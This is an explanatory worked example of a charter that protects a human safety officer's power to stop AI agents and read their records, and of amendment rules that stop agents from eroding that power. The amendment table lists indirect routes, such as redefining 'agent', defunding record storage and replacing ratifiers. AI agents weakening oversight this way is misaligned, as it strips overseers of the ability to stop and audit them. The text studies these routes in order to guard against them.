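Suppose Article 1 of the ten-agent town's charter reads: "The safety officer may stop any agent at any time. Every agent keeps a record of its actions for 90 days, which the officer may read." Five human ratifiers protect it under the following rules:

1. Any amendment that could loosen Article 1, wherever it appears in the charter, needs at least three approvals within 30 days. Two objections defeat it.
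2. Other amendments take effect after seven days, unless a ratifier claims that rule 1 applies.
3. Three ratifiers can tighten Article 1 at once, without the agents' votes.
4. A loosening lapses after six months unless the ratifiers renew it. The second renewal makes it permanent.
5. Any ratifier can suspend a new amendment for 11 days in an emergency.
6. Rules 1 to 6 have the same protection as Article 1.

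The agents pass each of these amendments with at least seven votes.

| Amendment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Spend more on research and less on marketing | Waits seven days, then passes |
| Keep records for 180 days | Waits seven days, then passes |
| Keep records for 30 days | Waits up to 30 days for the ratifiers; if they approve, lasts six months |
| Require two officers to agree on every stop | Needs ratification; fails if two ratifiers see that it makes stopping harder |
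| Define "agent" to exclude temporary copies | Needs ratification, even if the change is in a glossary |
| Let agents replace a ratifier by seven votes | Needs ratification because of rule 6; fails if two object |
| Stop paying for the storage of records | Passes after seven days unless a ratifier notices the effect |

The last amendment shows why rule 2 lets each ratifier classify amendments individually. If one ratifier notices the connection between the storage budget and the officer's right to read records, that ratifier can move the amendment to the stricter procedure. If nobody does, three ratifiers can restore the budget under rule 3, as long as that rule covers spending needed to make Article 1 work.

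The clause will also need updating, for example if the agents start to run as hundreds of short-lived copies, so that stopping one leaves the others working. Three ratifiers can extend the officer's power the same day to cover every copy of an agent, even if all ten agents object.

Loosening a rule takes longer, even when the change is necessary. Suppose a new privacy law requires the company to delete customer data after 30 days, which makes the 90-day records unlawful. The agents propose 30 days and the ratifiers approve. If the ratifiers then forget to renew the change, the charter goes back to a rule that nobody can lawfully follow. The designer could prevent this by sending reminders well before the six months are up, or by letting the ratifiers make a change permanent immediately when the law requires it.

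The ratifiers might also ignore the original proposal. Treating their silence as consent would fix the records problem but weaken the protection of the stop power. A better penalty for silence is to replace the ratifiers. If fewer than three respond within 30 days, an outside body that the agents don't control could appoint substitutes, who would have another 30 days to decide. Replacement doesn't help when ratifiers read a necessary amendment and wrongly reject it. In that case, the agents can only explain the problem better and propose the amendment again.
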